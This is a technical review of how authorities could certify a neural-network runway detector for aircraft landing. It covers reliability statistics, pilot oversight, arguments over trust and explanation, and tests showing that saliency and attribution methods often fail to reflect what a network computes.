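The RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) starts from the American rate of 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. A fleet of a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to do this. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so showing that the injury rate is no higher would take only a few million miles without an injury.

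So what testers can show depends on the target and on the evidence they can gather, with no universal limit. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back after 20 years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complain that people credit them with a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, which they never proposed.

Simulation has made some of that evidence much faster to gather. A thousand computers that each simulate one approach per second would finish 3 billion approaches in five weeks. Littlewood and Strigini accept that fast computers have made it easier to run enough tests, but they warn that the doubt is then about whether the test equipment is accurate and the results are judged correctly. For a camera system, the simulated images must also be realistic. If one real approach in a million has a kind of glare that the simulator cannot produce, and the network fails whenever that glare occurs,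 the real failure rate is at least one in a million, however many simulated approaches succeed.

### Why approval also relies on rigour

Software certification largely avoids this counting problem. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, explains that the guidelines for airborne software deliberately omit failure probabilities and rely on assurance levels instead. An earlier edition of DO-178 gave the reason: the available methods of estimating the probability of remaining errors did not "yield results in which confidence can be placed to the level required". Littlewood and Strigini criticized this position. In their reading, the authorities required a very low failure probability, conceded that nobody could demonstrate it, and then accepted another method that was also insufficient.

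Their criticism is fair, but rigorous development contributes something that counting cannot. Rushby shows this with a formula for the chance that a system runs for n hours without failing:

P(no failure in n hours) = P(no faults) + P(faults) × (1 − f)ⁿ

Here f is the chance that a faulty system fails in any one hour. As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, but the first does not change. If requirements, reviews and tests justify 90% confidence that the code contains no dangerous fault, the system has at least a 90% chance of completing a service life of any length without failure. Littlewood and Strigini likewise treat good practice as evidence that software may be perfect rather than that it has a particular failure rate.

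A 90% chance that a type has no fault is not enough by itself. If authorities approved ten types on this basis, they could expect one to contain a fault, so they would also want a record of safe operation. The 90% figure is also hard to justify. The National Academies warn that even an organisation with the best process can produce seriously flawed software, and in 2011 Littlewood and Strigini found little hard evidence of how much the recommended practices improve the chance that software is free of faults.

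This argument is weaker for a neural network than for ordinary code because, as Rushby points out, a network lacks the requirements and visible design that would justify such confidence. Its developer also usually expects some wrong outputs. A failure rate therefore makes more sense for a network than for a program that might be perfect. Pai defines this rate as the share of incorrect outputs, with each input weighted by how often it occurs. A fixed network always gives the same answer to the same image, so the only randomness is in which images it receives.

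Pai expects authorities to demand both a development level and a numerical target from learned components. His example is a camera system that warns the crew of a taxiing aircraft about no-entry signs. The pilot is already looking for the signs, so a missed warning counts as minor, and Pai calculates a limit of 2 failures in 10,000 flights for the learned part. By the 3/p rule, 15,000 flights without a failure would support that limit, and an airline could collect that many. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that developers who can measure reliability but only follow a standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk.

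### When a pilot can catch the error

The runway detector may not have to meet the target alone, because the pilot may notice when it is wrong:

team failure rate = rate of misleading guidance × pilot's miss rate

Suppose the system misleads on 1 approach in 10,000 and the pilot misses 1 in 10 of these errors. The team then fails once in 100,000 approaches, or 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. This may meet the target for a major failure if nothing else contributes to the same failure condition. If the failure is catastrophic, the pilot can miss no more than 1 error in 100,000. Under the 3/p rule, pilots would have to catch about 300,000 errors in a row to support that claim, compared with about 30 for a miss rate below 1 in 10.

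A good explanation could lower the miss rate. If the highlight makes a misidentified taxiway obvious and the pilot now misses 1 error in 50, the team fails twice in a million approaches. But an explanation can also make a wrong output more convincing. Suppose that in haze the highlight traces two crisp edges around the taxiway, and pilots take this as a sign of careful work and miss 3 errors in 10. The team now fails 3 times in 100,000 approaches, three times the limit for a major failure, although the network's accuracy has not changed.

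An ordinary trial might not reveal that dangerous misses have tripled. Suppose pilots without the highlight abandon 1 good approach in 100, and pilots with it abandon only 1 in 1,000. The share of correct decisions over all approaches then rises from about 99.0% to 99.9%, which makes the display look like a clear success.

Salako and Muhammad analysed the equivalent problem for a car's safety monitor, which can fail by intervening needlessly or by letting a dangerous manoeuvre through. They found that a log that records failures without their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to be cautious. They also describe a difficulty that applies to abandoned approaches, which is that nobody can observe where the guidance would have led once the pilot has climbed away. An analyst has to reconstruct it from the recorded data.

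The multiplication is valid only if the miss rate applies to the errors this system makes. An instructor might insert artificial errors into simulated approaches in clear weather and find that pilots miss 1 in 10. But if nine-tenths of the network's errors happen in haze, where pilots miss half of them, and the other tenth in clear weather, the true miss rate is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 46%. The team then fails 4.6 times in 100,000 approaches instead of once.

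Littlewood and Strigini describe this effect in backup software. Even when separate teams write two versions of a program, an input that makes one fail is more likely to make the other fail, because some inputs are harder. The same problem affects a pilot and a camera looking at the same runway through the same haze. The highlight cannot be an independent check either, since it depends on the network that made the mistake.

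Collecting the system's own errors is slow. At a rate of one error per 10,000 approaches, finding 30 errors takes about 300,000 approaches. The developer can replay these to pilots in a simulator, but pilots who meet 30 errors in a week will be on their guard. In service, an airline pilot who flies 500 approaches a year would meet one every 20 years on average. Rushby adds that research on explanations usually assumes a neutral listener, whereas people in an emergency have often already settled on a wrong idea.

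For these reasons, the pilot's vigilance needs separate evidence, which can come only from experiments with people. In *Approach and Guiding Principles for Developing AI/ML Components and their Standards*, a NASA presentation to the FAA, Neogi (2024) treats any human behaviour that a learned component relies on as an assumption that someone has to check.

The applicant also has to avoid counting the pilot's vigilance twice. In Pai's example, a missed warning is classified as minor because the pilot is the main safeguard, so the applicant cannot then multiply the system's failure rate by the pilot's miss rate to meet the target for minor failures.

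### Knowing the mechanism

All these calculations treat the next approach as another draw from an unknown population. Engineers test a bridge differently, by loading it beyond the heaviest traffic they expect and measuring how far it bends. They know that lighter loads will bend it less, so one good test covers countless combinations of lorries that they never tried.

This is the best reply to the claim that explanations cannot show much about failure rates. If an explanation showed that a network used a similarly regular mechanism, a few well-chosen tests could support a claim about millions of untested approaches. Suppose the runway detector locates each corner from the lines where tarmac meets grass, and its error grows steadily as the contrast across those lines falls. Contrast would then have the same role as load, and tests at the lowest permitted contrast would cover every image with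 higher contrast.

The bridge argument depends on continuity and on knowing which quantity causes the stress. Littlewood and Strigini observe that neither condition normally holds for software, and Neogi makes much the same point about machine learning. Software tends to fail on odd combinations of circumstances rather than at the extreme of a single quantity. A useful explanation of a network would have to show that the network is an exception.

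Conservative Bayesian inference can be used to calculate how much such an explanation would be worth. An ordinary Bayesian calculation requires a prior probability for every possible failure rate. Few people can justify a complete set of these probabilities, and when failures are very rare, the result depends heavily on the details they invent. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) was early work on methods that require only partial prior beliefs. In the version that Zhao and colleagues developed for cars, the assessor states only a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than some ambitious goal ε. The calculation then uses the most pessimistic set of beliefs consistent with that statement.

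After n trials without a failure, the worst case puts all the favourable belief exactly at ε and all the rest just above the required limit p. Confidence that the system meets the limit is then at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Let the goal be ten times stricter than the limit, and let the authority want 95% confidence at the end. Solving the formula for n gives the number of failure-free approaches that the developer still needs:

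| Confidence in the stricter goal before testing | Approaches for a major failure (limit 10⁻⁵) | Approaches for a catastrophic failure (limit 10⁻⁹) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 330,000 | 3.3 billion |
| 90% | 83,000 | 830 million |
| 94% | 21,000 | 210 million |
| 95% | none | none |

For a major failure, an explanation that helped to raise confidence before testing from 50% to 90% would reduce the testing needed by about three-quarters. For a catastrophic failure, even 94% confidence would leave 210 million hours of test flying, more than twice the example fleet's total lifetime hours. A test programme of 100,000 hours would add almost nothing, so the explanation and the other development evidence would have to provide the full 95% confidence before the first test flight.

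Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that confidence on how many similar systems, verified in a similar way, turned out to be sound after long operation. Littlewood and Strigini give the rule that if a method has succeeded in all n attempts, an observer who started with no opinion should put the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 95% would take 18 systems that had each demonstrated ultra-high reliability and whose explained mechanisms had all held up in service. No such record exists for image networks because, as Valentin and colleagues acknowledge, a full account of the networks' mechanisms remains out of reach.

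Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that when tests may influence or resemble one another, an assessor needs a minimum level of prior confidence for testing to be useful. Below that level, a long run of good results eventually lowers confidence, because the tests may only have repeated one another. Knowing the network's mechanism could help the assessor detect such repetition. It might reveal, for example, that 10,000 approaches over bright painted markings all exercised the same part of the network, and that none tested what happens without the markings.

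To support a catastrophic-level claim, the explanation would have to show not only which pixels mattered but also that the mechanism determines the output on every image in the operational design domain, and that no other part of the network takes over when snow hides the edges. It would also have to quantify the error.

The conditions on which the mechanism depends must also hold in flight. If the edges vanish on one approach in a million and nothing detects it, the developer cannot use the mechanism to claim a failure rate below one in a million. This reasoning cautiously assumes that the system fails whenever one of the assumptions does, as Littlewood and Strigini recommend. The account of the mechanism might also be wrong. They make this point about mathematical proofs of software, which can contain errors and describe a model of the product instead of the product itself. If a proof turns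 out to be wrong, the true failure rate could still be high or low.

An authority could ask for less evidence when a type enters service, because only a few aircraft are flying then. Rushby suggests seeking confidence in the first six months and using that record to justify the next six. He reports that, in the worst case, a developer who is more than 90% confident that the system has no faults needs failure-free experience equal to about a tenth of the whole period to be covered. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives worst-case probabilities for this sort of prediction. Starting with a few aircraft limits how many people are exposed before evidence accumulates, but the decision to carry the first passengers still rests on the prior belief that the system has no faults.

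The other option is to design the aircraft so that its safety depends on a less ambitious claim about the network. Under 1991 British guidance for nuclear plants, cited by Littlewood and Strigini, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Separate safety mechanisms had to provide any further reduction in risk. Showing that a landing network meets the same target would take about 30,000 failure-free approaches, which a developer could feasibly fly or record. Independent equipment would have to catch nearly all the remaining errors.

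## Arguments over whether trust requires explanation

Whatever failure rate an authority accepts, a pilot still has to decide on each approach whether to depend on the landing system. Some engineers and philosophers think nobody has good reason to depend on it without an explanation of how it reaches its results. Others think a good record is enough, as it is for most cockpit equipment. If the first group is right, an authority that approves an unexplained network is asking pilots to trust it without good reason, even if it rarely fails.

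### What a teammate needs and what a certifier needs

A 2010 US Air Force study described the need for ways to establish "certifiable trust in autonomous systems" as the greatest technological barrier to benefiting from such systems. Lyons, Clark and colleagues (2017), in *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems*, took up the phrase. They point out that testing tries to remove risk, while trust means accepting some. They therefore want the designers, testers and users of a system to share an understanding of what it is for and where its limits lie, and they list what each group should know. For the landing system, the lists for users and testers might look like this:

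| Subject | What the pilot should know | What the tester should check |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | The system guides approaches to the selected runway and goes blank when unsure | It keeps to that purpose in a wide variety of situations |
| Environment | Haze and low sun make it less accurate | Corner errors stay within limits across a representative range of light and weather |
| Task | Which runway it is tracking and what it will do next | It meets its performance standards in diverse scenarios |
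| Analysis | How it finds corners and why it might misplace them | Its behaviour follows its programmed principles in representative cases |
| Teamwork | Which checks belong to the pilot and when control passes back | Control passes back at sensible points in the approach |

The highlighted pixels show only part of one thing Lyons and colleagues want the pilot to know about, the system's analysis. They warn that this kind of information can overload a busy operator or confuse a novice, and they think it probably belongs in training. Much of what they want the pilot to know concerns the system's purpose, its limits and how work is divided between pilot and system, which a manual and a good simulator course can teach.

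The tester's entries are about performance in many situations. According to Lyons and colleagues, the certifier has to argue, with evidence, that the system will always behave as intended, which makes learning software the hardest component to accept. They propose adding exercises in which people and machine face increasingly difficult scenarios together. They hope this will make certification less burdensome, but say existing requirements still apply.

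Pilots would learn a lot about the landing system from the exercises, but even 10,000 simulated approaches would be far too few for the authority to learn much about rare failures. The article also asks designers to make behaviour traceable to code, which nobody can do for the runway detector's learned weights.

Lyons and colleagues also quote the converse claim, from a 2014 National Academies report on autonomy in civil aviation: verification, validation and certification are "necessary but not sufficient to engender stakeholder trust" in advanced adaptive systems. This is plausible, since pilots who had heard about one bad approach might switch off the landing system even if an authority had certified it on excellent evidence. Certification does persuade some people, such as passengers, who rarely know anything about an aircraft's software and rely on those who built and approved it. *I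 don't think people are ready to trust these algorithms*, a study of software for diagnosing rare diseases, adopts a similar idea of indirect trust, in which people trust a tool because they trust its developers and those who control its quality.

The National Academies' claim does not imply that explanations should fill the gap. Lyons and colleagues describe an experiment by Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015) in which a robot guided people through a virtual building. After the robot made navigation errors, people tended not to follow it in an emergency. An explanation or apology right after the mistake made no difference. When the robot gave the same message just before people chose whether to follow it, their trust was completely restored, although the robot was no better at finding the exit. A landing system could regain its pilots' trust this way without becoming safer.

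### Trusting what works

The demand for explanation has a long history in medicine. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, London (2019) describes the view that experts must be able to justify their recommendations as well as get them right. Such a justification draws on a causal model of the field and on principles for acting on it. The landing system's hand-written code could meet that demand, because an engineer can use the geometry of the camera and the runway to justify the position it calculates. The corner detector could not, because no principle of optics or aviation determines its weights.

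London rejects a general requirement for explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium for mood disorders without a settled account of why it helps. He argues that when knowledge of causes is this incomplete, explaining a result can be less important than being able to produce it and check that it is accurate.

Durán and Jongsma (2021) similarly argue in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* that a doctor may believe an algorithm's result if there is good evidence that the process behind it is reliable, such as tests, robustness checks and a record of successful use. But they don't think this is enough to justify acting on the result. A doctor who rightly believes that a scan shows a tumour must still decide whether surgery is best for the patient.

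On this view, the authority's evidence is what entitles a pilot to trust the system. Pilots already depend on radio altimeters, though few could explain the signal processing inside one. The argument therefore works well for the landing system in ordinary conditions, but it has three difficulties.

The first is that an average error rate can mislead. In the earlier example, the system made errors on 1 approach in 10,000, and nine-tenths of those errors happened in haze. If haze affects 1 approach in 100, the error rate is about 1 in 110 in haze and about 1 in 99,000 in clear air. A pilot who knows only the overall rate will trust the system far too much in haze. To correct this, the pilot needs the error rate in haze, which comes from tests and not from an explanation of one approach.

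The second difficulty is that someone has to establish that the system is reliable. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the medical debate, quotes the view that clinicians don't need an in-depth explanation of each result if they are satisfied that the technology is accurate and reliable. Doctors can often get that assurance from trials, because a drug that helps one patient in five shows its effect in a trial of a few hundred people. But nobody can fly the 3 billion approaches needed to show that catastrophic failures are rare enough when landing in fog. London's argument therefore removes one reason to demand explanations, but the authority still lacks enough evidence of reliability.

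The third concerns whose reliability the tests measure. Tate cites software for reading medical images that helped doctors find cancers in controlled experiments but raised costs without improving detection in ordinary practice. One proposed reason, he reports, is that people behave differently when they know they are in an experiment. Pilots might likewise do worse with the runway detector on routine flights than in a trial.

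### Handlers and dogs

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, also defends trust without transparency, but he bases that trust on familiarity as well as test results. He compares the operators of opaque military systems with the handlers of war dogs. A handler can't see into a dog's mind, but can trust the dog after learning from long experience what it will do and when it is likely to misbehave.

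Wood relies on research by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who found that the words people use about trust fall into four groups, which describe someone as reliable, capable, sincere or ethical. Being reliable and capable earns *performance trust*, while being sincere and ethical earns *moral trust*. A weapon that always hits enemy vehicles but ignores nearby civilians might earn plenty of performance trust but no moral trust. One that holds fire near civilians would strike less reliably but might deserve more trust overall.

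Designers of a landing system face a similar trade-off, though without such moral choices. One version might always offer guidance and mislead the pilot once in 10,000 approaches. Another might give no guidance on 2 approaches in 100 and mislead the pilot only once in 100,000. An airline worried about delays might trust the first version more, while an authority considering landings in fog would prefer the second. Which version is more trustworthy depends on what someone wants to trust it to do.

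According to Wood, an opaque system that works as intended under many different test conditions can earn trust as capable and reliable. We already trust other people, who are also opaque. He adds that explanations do not remove the need for trust, because the operator must also trust the explanation. A system that offers no explanations may even seem more trustworthy than one that sometimes offers wrong ones, because its operator knows that some of the judgement is theirs.

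The comparison with people is weaker than it looks. An examiner can license a pilot after a few test flights because long experience has shown how human skill carries over from one situation to another. A pilot who can land on a wet runway at one airport will recognise a wet runway at the next. We have no such experience with neural networks, and one might work in rain at ten airports and fail at the eleventh because the grass is a different colour.

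Instead of explanations, Wood wants handlers to take part in a system's training, learn what data it uses, try to trick it, and help investigate its mistakes. Landing crews could do some of this. A pilot who spent a day reviewing recorded approaches on which the detector failed might learn that it is unreliable in haze near a parallel taxiway, and could act on that without an explanation that highlights pixels.

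However, familiarity produces trust more easily than it produces accurate judgement. Wood offers as evidence that pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist knows more about why animals behave as they do. He concedes in a note that owners are not always as good at predicting behaviour. Lyons and colleagues cite research in which experts judged the trustworthiness of autonomous systems better than novices did because they understood the systems better.

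The analogy is also hard to apply to an airline fleet. A dog usually works with a few people over several years, while thousands of pilots might fly with the same network, and a software update could replace it overnight. The pilots would also have practised mainly on its common errors, because rare ones are seldom seen in training. Wood acknowledges another difference, that one mistake can spread across many networked machines. In the landing example, the same detector may mark the taxiway for every aircraft that carries it and approaches the same airport through the same haze, even if the aircraft aren't connected.

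### Reasons that people owe to one another

Reliability and familiarity may justify trust without settling what happens after a mistake. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, start from the reasons people want explanations. A regulator may want to check compliance before a system enters service, an operator may want to decide whether to act on a result, and someone harmed by a decision may want to contest it. McDermid and colleagues call these reasons broadly ethical because they concern what people and organisations owe one another.

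McDermid and colleagues then distinguish between describing what influenced an output and justifying it. A method such as LIME does the first, which may help show how the output came about. It does not give a *normative* explanation, meaning a good reason that justifies the output to the people it affects. If the landing system guides an aircraft onto a taxiway, the highlight may show that the detector relied on the taxiway's edges. It cannot show why the developer trained the detector on so few hazy images or judged the result safe enough. Only the people who made those choices can give reasons for them, and they must answer for them.

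McDermid and colleagues give a medical example of how an explanation can prompt such questions. They compared two neural networks that predict when an intensive-care patient is ready to come off a ventilator. The networks were trained on 1,839 hospital admissions and were almost equally accurate, at 86.5% and 87.1%, on 231 others. An explanation method called DeepLIFT showed that the slightly less accurate network gave almost no importance to age, gender or ethnicity and more to things a doctor would consider, such as the depth of the patient's breaths. The other network gave more importance to age and gender. McDermid and colleagues conclude that performance figures alone are not enough to judge whether a model is fit to advise in a safety-critical situation.

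This is a good objection to a simple version of the reliability view. Two runway detectors might score equally well in tests even though one relies on the painted markings and the other on a row of hangars. An explanation could reveal the difference and give the authority a reason to demand tests at airports without hangars, which would show which detector was safer. A regulator could likewise ask about the ventilator comparison, but it doesn't prove which network would do better in another hospital. McDermid and colleagues themselves warn that a model that ignores ethnicity is not necessarily less biased.

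The argument from accountability is weaker for the pilot. Someone refused a loan needs reasons to contest the refusal, since the bank will not reverse it just because the applicant objects. A pilot can reject the landing system's guidance by climbing away, without having to offer proof first, and so needs a timely sign that something is wrong. McDermid and colleagues make a similar concession about self-driving cars, doubting that explanations during the journey would be useful to drivers.

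After an accident, investigators and courts need to know what happened, but they can wait for the answer. If the aircraft records the camera images and the exact software version, engineers can reproduce a fixed network's output on the ground and apply any explanation method they like. The manufacturer would have a duty to the public to keep a good record even if the cockpit display showed no highlights.

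An authority could still make such a record a condition of approval. Regulators already require airliners to carry flight recorders, although a recorder does not prevent the crash it records. Explanations could likewise be compulsory because they are owed to people who may need answers later, but that would not make them evidence that crashes are rare. The design explanation is different because the developer's reasons for choosing the data and the model matter for both accountability and safety. McDermid and colleagues expect explainability to help justify those choices in assurance cases. They think its role may grow because checks on machine learning seem unlikely to become as rigorous as those on ordinary software.

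### Tool or teammate

The two aviation authorities disagree about whether to speak of trust in AI at all. The FAA treats AI as an algorithm or a computer and tells the industry to avoid personifying it. In its view, AI can perform autopilot functions but cannot be a copilot, and it can affect the crew's tasks without being part of the crew. One reason is that a pilot who thinks of the system as a colleague may expect it to fail as a colleague would. A human copilot who is asked "Are you sure that's the runway?" can look again and check the chart, but a detector that has mistaken a taxiway for the runway will keep marking it as long as the images look the same. The FAA wants pilots to understand that they cannot reason or negotiate with the system.

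EASA, by contrast, presents its Level 2 as "human-AI teaming" and says this calls for new guidance on human factors, whereas the FAA expects existing principles to be mostly sufficient. Inside Unmanned Systems' *EASA discusses autonomous operations in new artificial intelligence paper* reports that the agency emphasises building trust in AI applications.

Wood is closer to EASA here, and goes further. He thinks operators should regard opaque systems as collaborators whether or not the systems are agents, because someone who thinks of a system as a hammer will not watch it closely enough. The FAA and Wood both worry that people will misunderstand how the machine can fail. Experiments are needed to show which vocabulary better prevents this, and the answer may differ between a soldier who trains with one system for months and an airline pilot who learns it in a two-week course.

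Building trust is also a risky goal for a safety authority, because people can regain trust in a system that hasn't improved, as they did with the guide robot. *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* reports agreement among doctors and other specialists that only warranted trust should be promoted. If EASA means warranted trust, its goal is compatible with the FAA's. The applicant would first have to show that the system is trustworthy and then help pilots recognise when it is.

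The FAA objects to describing AI as a person mainly because doing so blurs who is responsible for safe operation. The agency says that as automation takes over a task, responsibility for that task moves from the operator to the designer, who must specify which responsibilities remain with people. Designers and maintainers are accountable for the AI unless the law provides otherwise, but American rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the operation of the aircraft.

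Suppose the landing system marks a taxiway as the runway in haze and the pilot lands on it. Under the FAA's approach, investigators would look at which tasks the designer had left to the pilot. If the procedures required the pilot to identify the runway by eye before descending below 200 feet, the pilot had a clear duty and may have failed to meet it. If an autopilot was landing in fog and the designer had given the pilot no such check, the designer would be accountable for the error.

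If the pilot and the system are a team and the pilot oversees the system's decisions, the division of responsibility is less clear. The pilot shares the task and could have overridden the system, which makes the pilot easy to blame. Wood similarly holds his handlers responsible for what their systems do, but he also gives them a role in training and a say in repairs, neither of which an airline pilot would have. EASA's demand that the human role be realistic gives pilots some protection, because the applicant must show that a pilot could have caught the error.

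An explanation could also shift blame from the designer to the pilot. If the cockpit display highlighted the taxiway before the landing, the manufacturer's lawyers could argue that the pilot ignored a warning, even if hardly any pilot would have noticed it in time.

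## Tests of whether explanations match the system's computation

The lawyers' argument would work only if the highlight showed what the detector had relied on. Computer scientists have tested whether several popular kinds of explanation accurately show what a system relied on, and some fail badly. An inaccurate explanation is poor evidence of anything, whether in court, in a cockpit or in an assurance case. Even an accurate explanation is evidence only about the cases it covers.

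### How the main methods score an image

Most post-hoc methods give each part of the input a score for its importance, called an attribution. For an image, software displays the scores as a heat map. A toy example makes the methods easy to compare. Suppose the runway detector also reports its confidence, from 0 to 1, that the image contains a runway. Only two things affect this confidence: the painted markings (m) and the side edges (e). Each ranges from 0 when hidden to 1 when fully visible. Two networks use them differently:

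Network A: confidence = m + e − m × e

Network B: confidence = (m + e) / 2

On a clear day, m and e are both 1, and both networks output a confidence of 1. If snow hides the markings, Network A still outputs 1 because either cue is enough, but Network B's confidence drops to 0.5.

The *gradient* method measures how much the confidence would change if one part of the image changed very slightly. A single backward calculation through the network measures this for every pixel. In Network B, the gradient is 0.5 for each cue. In Network A, the gradient for the markings is 1 − e, which is zero when the edges are fully visible. Likewise, the gradient for the edges is zero when the markings are fully visible. The heat map for Network A would therefore be blank on a clear day, although its confidence would fall to 0 if both cues disappeared.

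*Integrated gradients* is a variant designed to avoid this problem. It moves in small steps from a baseline, often a black image, to the real image and adds up the gradients along the way:

score of feature j = (xⱼ − bⱼ) × ∫₀¹ [gradient for feature j at b + α(x − b)] dα

Here x is the real image, b is the baseline, and α runs from 0 to 1. For Network A, the gradient for the markings at step α is 1 − α, which averages 0.5 over the path. The markings therefore score 0.5, and so do the edges.

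LIME's formula is a weighted sum. With two cues, LIME fits that sum to only four copies of the image: both cues visible, markings only, edges only, and neither. Network A's outputs for these are 1, 1, 1 and 0. If all four copies count equally, the best-fitting sum is 0.25 + 0.5m + 0.5e, where m and e are 1 when the markings and edges are visible and 0 when they are hidden, so each cue again scores 0.5. In practice, LIME gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. The sum predicts a confidence of 0.75 when snow hides the markings, but Network A's output is 1.

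*Shapley values* come from game theory, where they divide a payoff fairly among players. To calculate them for an image, software adds the parts one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each part raises the confidence. In Network A, the markings raise it by 1 if they are added before the edges and by 0 if they are added after, so their Shapley value is 0.5. An image divided into 50 patches has about 10¹⁵ combinations of visible and hidden patches, so SHAP, the usual software for this, estimates the values from a sample of combinations.

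| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence with both cues visible | 1 | 1 |
| Confidence when snow hides the markings | 1 | 0.5 |
| Gradient score for the markings | 0 | 0.5 |
| Integrated-gradients, LIME or Shapley score for the markings | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The integrated gradients, LIME and Shapley scores are all calculated correctly, but they give identical explanations for the two networks, so an authority could not use them to find out which network works in snow.

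### Scrambling the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether heat maps depend on the network at all. They replaced the learned weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, from output to input. This destroys what the network has learned, so a heat map that reflects that learning should change a great deal. They compared the maps before and after using measures of visual similarity and rank correlation, which measures how closely two maps agree on the order of the pixels' importance.

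Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced nearly the same map however many layers were randomized. So did a method that combines it with GradCAM, which calculates gradients at one of the network's late layers. The maps from plain gradients and from GradCAM alone changed, as they should. With integrated gradients, the outline of a small bird in a photograph remained visible after several blocks of layers were randomized, but the signs of the scores, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the answer, became unreliable almost immediately.

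In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the false labels. These networks did no better than guessing on new images, but guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten zero, as if the network had learned to recognise it.

Such maps look convincing partly because the integrated gradients formula multiplies by the difference between the image and the baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel always scores zero, and bright shapes tend to stand out whatever the network does with them. Adebayo and colleagues also found that some heat maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a standard image filter that uses no trained network. This is a particular problem for landing, because a runway in an image consists largely of straight edges. A filter could trace those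 edges and give the pilot a convincing highlight unrelated to how the network detected the runway.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later showed that whether guided backpropagation passes depends on the images in the test. When each image contained two objects and only one determined the label, both ordinary and guided backpropagation highlighted that object and passed. An applicant would therefore have to repeat the test on runway images rather than cite a general result. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies the tests to networks that locate objects, which are more like the runway detector.

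Passing the test shows only that the heat map changes when the network's weights do, not that the map describes the network correctly. Plain gradients pass, yet in Network A they give both cues a score of zero.

### When methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work. Twenty-two said they almost always apply more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One described a loan refusal where bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

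Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on models that predict criminal risk, credit risk, the topic of a news article and the object in a photograph. For the news model, they listed the 11 words each method scored highest. For most pairs of methods, fewer than a tenth of the words had the same rank in both lists. For photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP, which both scored patches of the image, had a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, scored individual pixels and had a correlation of 0.001.

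Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. In Network A, the gradient correctly shows that fading the markings slightly would change nothing, and the Shapley value correctly shows their average contribution when the image is built up from nothing. These are answers to different questions, and people seldom know which question they need answered. When Krishna and colleagues showed data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses they either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they did not know what to do. A developer with six methods to choose from could also submit whichever produced the most reassuring heat maps, so an authority would want the developer to name the method before seeing the results.

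Agreement between explanation methods is not much better as evidence, since LIME and Shapley values agree perfectly about Networks A and B and both miss the difference that matters in snow. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that different methods give more similar explanations. This might spare engineers some confusion, but agreement that a developer has trained a network to produce is little evidence that the explanations are right.

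### A limit on what attributions can reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that the failure in the toy example is general. Its main theorem applies to methods with two properties. A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the difference between the output for the image and the average output for the baseline. In Network A, for example, 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 − 0. A method is *linear* if, in a model whose features do not interact, each feature gets the score it would get on its own. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, which users often take as a sign of reliability.

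Suppose an engineer wants to know whether the network's confidence would stay the same or collapse if the markings faded a little. According to the theorem, for any score the markings might receive, there is one network with that score whose confidence stays the same and another whose confidence collapses. This is possible because completeness constrains only the sum of the scores. A network can behave in any way near the real image and make up the difference somewhere between that image and the baseline. In the worst case, an engineer using only the scores can do no better than guess, and a rule that catches 90% of the networks that depend on the markings will also raise a false alarm for at least 90% of those that don't.

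The theorem covers every possible network, but training might produce only networks for which the scores are reliable. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tried to use the scores to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME, which the theorem does not cover, sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, every method tested performed close to chance.

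The image experiments tested explanations of single pixels, but the people approving a landing system don't need to know about individual pixels. Questions about a whole runway edge may be easier to answer, because neighbouring pixels on the edge are strongly correlated. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that when features are correlated, scores for single features fail even on very simple functions, while scores for groups of features can succeed.

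Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a more direct approach: changing the features in question many times and running the network each time. They calculate that about 20,000 runs can show with more than 90% reliability whether a 5% change to ten pixels moves the output by more than 1%, as long as the output can't change faster than the input. Engineers could likewise test whether the runway detector copes with snow, without using a heat map, by painting over the markings in recorded images and measuring how far the detected corners move.

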